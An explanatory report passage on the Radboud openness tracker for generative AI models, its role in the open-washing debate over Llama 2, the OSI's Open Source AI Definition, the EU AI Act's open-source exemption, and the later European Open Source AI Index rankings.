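The survey is good evidence that self-described open projects differed greatly in mid-2023 and that the gaps it identified were real. It doesn't reliably show how common those gaps were, because with 15 projects, changing one mark moves a percentage by almost seven points. It also provides little evidence about companies that released weights without claiming to be open, because of its entry rules.

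A model's place in the ranking does not indicate its quality, because "Opening up ChatGPT" left performance to the leaderboards. Falcon-40B-instruct led Hugging Face's performance leaderboard in June 2023 but has only 4.5 points in the tracker's last table, far behind BloomZ.

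## How did the tracker become the European index, and what influence did it have?

Liesenfeld and colleagues posted their paper online on 8 July 2023. Ten days later, the day before the Eindhoven conference opened, Meta announced Llama 2 and called it open source. The paper's survey had stopped in June, but the researchers were still updating the tracker, and within two weeks they had ranked Llama 2 near the bottom. That rating drew press attention to the project.

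### Llama 2 in the press

The magazine IEEE Spectrum covered the story under the headline "Llama and ChatGPT Are Not Open-Source", which the European Open Source AI Index later listed among its press coverage. According to *Meta generative ai models open source* (2023), a news report from that October, the magazine wrote that the Radboud researchers considered Meta's use of the term "misleading". In the trade press, WinBuzzer's *Study Finds Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's ChatGPT May Not Be as…* (2023) described Llama 2 as only slightly more transparent than ChatGPT. WinBuzzer wrongly credited the rating to the paper instead of the tracker, and gave Llama 2 175 billion parameters when its largest version has 70 billion.

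Journalists had other reasons to doubt Meta. On the day of the announcement, Robison (2023) reported in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* that the licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta and forbade using Llama 2 to improve other language models. The Open Source Initiative objected on the same grounds and asked Meta to correct its description. Its article *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* explains that an open-source licence may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of work.

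The tracker showed that a better licence would not have been enough, because Meta had also withheld the training code and data. Meta kept its wording and introduced Llama 3 as open source too in April 2024. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse complained that the mainstream press had repeated the claim for both models "almost without exception". Robison's headline is at least a partial exception, since it mentions the fine print.

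In October 2023 the two researchers presented the tracker to the OSI, in a webinar series on how to define open-source AI. Liesenfeld and colleagues described BloomZ there as "a paragon of openness" and Llama 2 as the least open of all the "open" models. By the tracker's last table, three models scored below Llama 2, but they were Meta's own Llama 3 and two models built on Llama 2, Solar and Xwin-LM.

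### From a survey to an argument about policy

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse presented their second paper in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024. It covered 40 text generators and six image generators, and it was much more combative than the first. Radboud University had announced the 2023 paper by saying that open alternatives to ChatGPT were on the rise. Its announcement of the second, *'Open-washing' generative AI*, was about how "Meta, Google and others feign openness".

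Three text generators, OLMo Instruct, BloomZ and AmberChat, came close to full openness. Roughly the bottom third offered weights and little else. All the big commercial developers in the survey (Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral) were in the lower ranks. *Not all 'open source' AI models are actually open* (Gibney, 2024) reported these results in Nature.

Among the image generators, only Stable Diffusion stood out, and several of the others were built on it. Outsiders could examine its training images, and auditors found legal problems and deeply offensive material. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suggested that such audits had made developers of image generators more cautious, which might explain why image generators often had licences forbidding harmful uses while text generators usually had unrestricted ones. A company might also prefer open-washing because the developers who disclosed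 their data were the ones who had to answer for it.

The paper describes how companies avoid this. Like most projects in the 2023 survey, they release a model by blog post. They call it open source and add tables of test results that resemble those in a scientific paper. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argued that this harms researchers, who can't study the models in the way "open source" implies. They argued that it also harms smaller developers, because the large companies attract the funding that truly open projects need. The claim about funding is plausible, but a survey of disclosures can't establish it.

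### Why the verdict changed

In 2023 every project had been "significantly more open than ChatGPT". A year later some were "barely more open", because the table now included less open models. ChatGPT had not become more open, and BloomZ and Open Assistant still scored well.

In the tracker's last table, nine models other than ChatGPT have fewer than four points, and all nine came out after the June 2023 survey. Five are Llama models or built on Llama 2. Large companies had discovered that they could release weights, withhold the rest and still call their models open. Smaller developers then built on those weights, so their models had the same gaps in disclosure. The survey's entry rule had also loosened, from projects that aimed at some openness to systems marketed as open.

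The top of the table also changed. OLMo Instruct, which scored highest, and AmberChat, which came third, were both newer than the first survey. So the range had widened in both directions, and "barely more open" describes only the lower end.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse said that Meta and Mistral had lowered the average openness of models. That average depends on which models the assessors add, and most of the Llama 2 versions from other developers lower it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also feared a general decline in efforts to build fully open systems. This has not clearly happened, since four of the index's top five systems in August 2026 came out after their paper.

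### Degrees of openness, or a line?

The 2024 paper mainly proposed that openness has several parts, each a matter of degree. It argued against any test that depends on a licence alone, because a company could put an approved licence on its weights, which reveal very little about how it made the model, and get the benefits of open source. The paper called a licence "a single pressure point" for lobbyists. It compared the risk to what happened to fair-trade coffee, which began as a grassroots movement to give farmers better terms. Companies such as Starbucks and Nestlé adopted the label, and its standards weakened.

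They took the argument to the OSI's forum. In the thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, they questioned whether a yes-or-no definition was wise and warned that a definition that was vague about datasets risked being "toothless".

The OSI wanted a definition that a system either meets or fails. Its blog post *There are no “Degrees of Open”* argues that freedom is binary, so software that restricts use or modification is not open source at all. The label is useful because a programmer who sees it knows what the licence allows without asking a lawyer, and a label that came in degrees would lose that advantage. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* similarly argues that people either can use, study, modify and share a system or they can't, and that gradients would blur that test. The OSI also hoped to influence policymakers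 with the definition, as *We finally have an ‘official’ definition for open source AI* reported.

The OSI published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. It requires the code for preparing the data and training the model, the weights, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes:

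| Training data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, modify and reshare it | Share it |
| Public: others can inspect it for as long as it stays available | Say exactly where to get it |
| Obtainable: others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Say exactly where to get it |
| Unshareable: for example, patients' records | Describe in detail what it is and how the developer collected it |

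The last class is the controversial one. The OSI defends it with the example of medical AI, where privacy law may prevent a hospital from sharing the records it trained on. With a detailed description, another hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. Copyright law in some countries also lets developers train on material they are not allowed to share. The OSI argues that a definition requiring every dataset to be released would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

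The final definition is therefore more than the licence test that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had criticised a few months earlier. On training data it can even be stricter than their score. OpenChat 3.5 has 9.5 points out of 14 in the tracker's last table despite its two zeros for training data, because a developer can make up for an omission in a total score by disclosing something else. The OSI's definition is a list of requirements, so nothing makes up for missing data information. Whether developers can compensate for omissions seems to be a more important disagreement than whether openness comes in degrees, although the debate was mostly about degrees.

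The OSI's trial of its definition shows how much the two methods differ. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Bloom, the model underlying BloomZ, one of the tracker's highest scorers, did not qualify because its licence forbids harmful uses, but it would probably have passed with a different licence. According to the OSI, Falcon would also probably have passed with different terms. That is hard to understand, since the definition requires training code and the tracker gives both its Falcon models zero for source code.

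The Open Source Initiative says that it reviews only legal documents and won't certify individual AI systems, so a developer can claim to meet the definition without anyone at the OSI checking. Someone else has to check such claims, and they would need a table of evidence for each component. In practice, the two projects could complement each other better than their argument suggests.

Other critics also wanted the OSI's definition to be more flexible. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, told ITPro for *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* that the OSI should have helped to define a "spectrum". The Linux Foundation had already proposed a compromise with three tiers of openness. Version 1.0 was still the version on the OSI's website in December 2026, when the OSI published *ATO 2026* (2026). Few prominent models meet the definition. Mozilla's *The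 State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the definition requires.

### What the AI Act exempts

The dispute matters more in Europe because the EU's AI Act treats open-source models differently. A company needs to know whether an exemption applies before it releases a model, and it can't tell from a score of 9.5. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accepted this and wrote that regulators could use their scores to set a cutoff.

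They were working from a February 2024 draft, which exempted models under a "free and open licence" from keeping technical documentation on training and testing. They wrote that such models would instead face a much vaguer duty to publish a summary of the training content, and they expected intense lobbying over the template for that summary.

Article 53 of the Act as adopted in June 2024 keeps the exemption but sets more conditions than a licence:

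- The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model.
- The developer must publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use.
- The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

A developer that qualifies does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish the summary of training content. Both duties also apply to closed models, so the summary is not a substitute for the waived documentation. According to the Act's preamble, the duties remain because an open-source release may reveal little about training data, a point also made in "Opening up ChatGPT".

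In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission interprets the licence condition strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it is limited to research or non-commercial use, or if its restrictions depend on the number of users. That seems to rule out Llama, whose licence has a threshold of 700 million users. The Commission also issued its template for the summary that month. The template requires developers to name the large public datasets they used and the web domains from which they collected the most text.

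The 2024 paper's warning about a loophole was therefore partly justified. Mistral's Mixtral has an Apache 2.0 licence but scores zero in the tracker's last table for source code and for both kinds of training data. A model like that could qualify for the exemption if its developer published enough about its architecture and use. But the loophole deprives the public of less information than the paper implies. The technical documentation goes to regulators on request and to companies that build on the model, so a developer that lost the exemption would not have to tell the public any more about its data.

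The adopted text of the Act lists conditions, so the European Open Source AI Index goes too far when it says that the Act "neither defines openness" nor explains how licences relate to it. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* is closer when it says that the EU wrote its own definition for the exemption. That definition requires much less than the OSI's, because it includes neither the training code nor the data among its requirements.

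### From the tracker to the index

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld launched the European Open Source AI Index on 24 February 2025. They stopped updating the old table and left it online as a historical record. Radboud University hosts the index, a small team of academics and community members runs it, and the Dutch Research Council helps fund it. Despite its name, it is not an EU body. Its articles criticise European developers too, faulting Germany's Teuken models for falling short of their makers' claims and calling the Mistral 3 family "lightweight on openness".

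The index kept the tracker's basic method, with three groups of features, evidence for each mark and public corrections. Its founders counted 15 features at the launch, although the index's own description and its home page in July 2025 give 14. The marks for tuning now refer to the "end user model", which suits systems with no human-feedback stage. The API feature also records the hidden instructions that a company gives its model before a conversation starts.

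The licence rule changed again. In 2024 the founders had accepted licences that forbid harmful uses, and they proposed on the OSI's forum that these count towards openness. By July 2025, projects in the European Open Source AI Index were assessed on whether OSI-approved licences covered the whole project, including all its data sources. The index now relies on the OSI's judgement of licences, although its founders had opposed the OSI's yes-or-no approach.

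The index covers code, images, video and audio as well as text, but the bigger changes are in how people can use the information. Its founders admitted that not everyone enjoys enormous tables, so they added text search, side-by-side comparisons and guides to particular questions, such as which models suit education. Readers can also filter by feature, for example to find every model with both source code and scientific documentation. This lets them set their own requirements, so a software package can't make up for missing data.

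In April 2025 the team began to sort models into three performance classes, called Limited, Full and Latest. A teacher choosing a model needs to know whether it is good enough for the job, and a ranking by openness alone will often put an old model at the top.

The version of the index generated on 27 August 2026 lists 123 systems in order of openness:

| Part of the list | Systems, most open first |
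|---|---|
| First ten | YuLan-Mini, Apertus, BloomZ, OLMo 3, SmolLM3, mT0, Amber, Pythia, Open Assistant, Lucie |
| Some well-known systems from the middle and lower ranks | GPT OSS (OpenAI), DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2.5, Gemma, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Last ten | MiniMax-M2.5, Llama-Sherkala, Cogito, Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma Japanese, Baichuan, Command A, Grok 2, Lumo |

YuLan-Mini comes from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in Beijing. OLMo had been first in July 2025. Lumo, in last place, is an assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton, which the index accused of setting "a new record in open-washing". Long stretches of the list run in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that many systems are tied, so exact places mean little.

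A single company's systems can rank far apart. Meta's speech-recognition system Omnilingual ASR is 16th and its Llama 3 is 117th, while OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper is 20th, well above GPT OSS. This supports the decision to grade systems instead of companies. LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder both passed the OSI's trial, but the index ranks Amber seventh and Crystal, apparently the same model as CrystalCoder, 111th. Different criteria could hardly explain such a gap, so the entry for Crystal may be incomplete or wrong.

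### Who used it?

The project's influence on companies is hard to establish. DataEthics.eu, drawing on the 2024 paper, reported that Mistral, once considered an open-washer, now calls its models "open weight", while Meta had not changed its label. But Mistral may have been responding to the OSI, the coming law or critics in general. The index's list of press coverage includes *Governing AI for humanity*, the 2024 report of a United Nations advisory body. A mention in the report shows that policy advisers knew of the work, but not that it changed their recommendations.

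Better evidence of the tracker's influence comes from researchers who adopted its method. In 2025 Roser Batlle-Roca and colleagues adapted it for systems that generate music, as MusGO. Using survey replies from 110 researchers, they chose 13 features, eight essential and five desirable. They graded 16 music generators on these features and, like the Radboud group, published the results in a table that anyone can challenge or add to. They also changed the method by not weighting all features equally.
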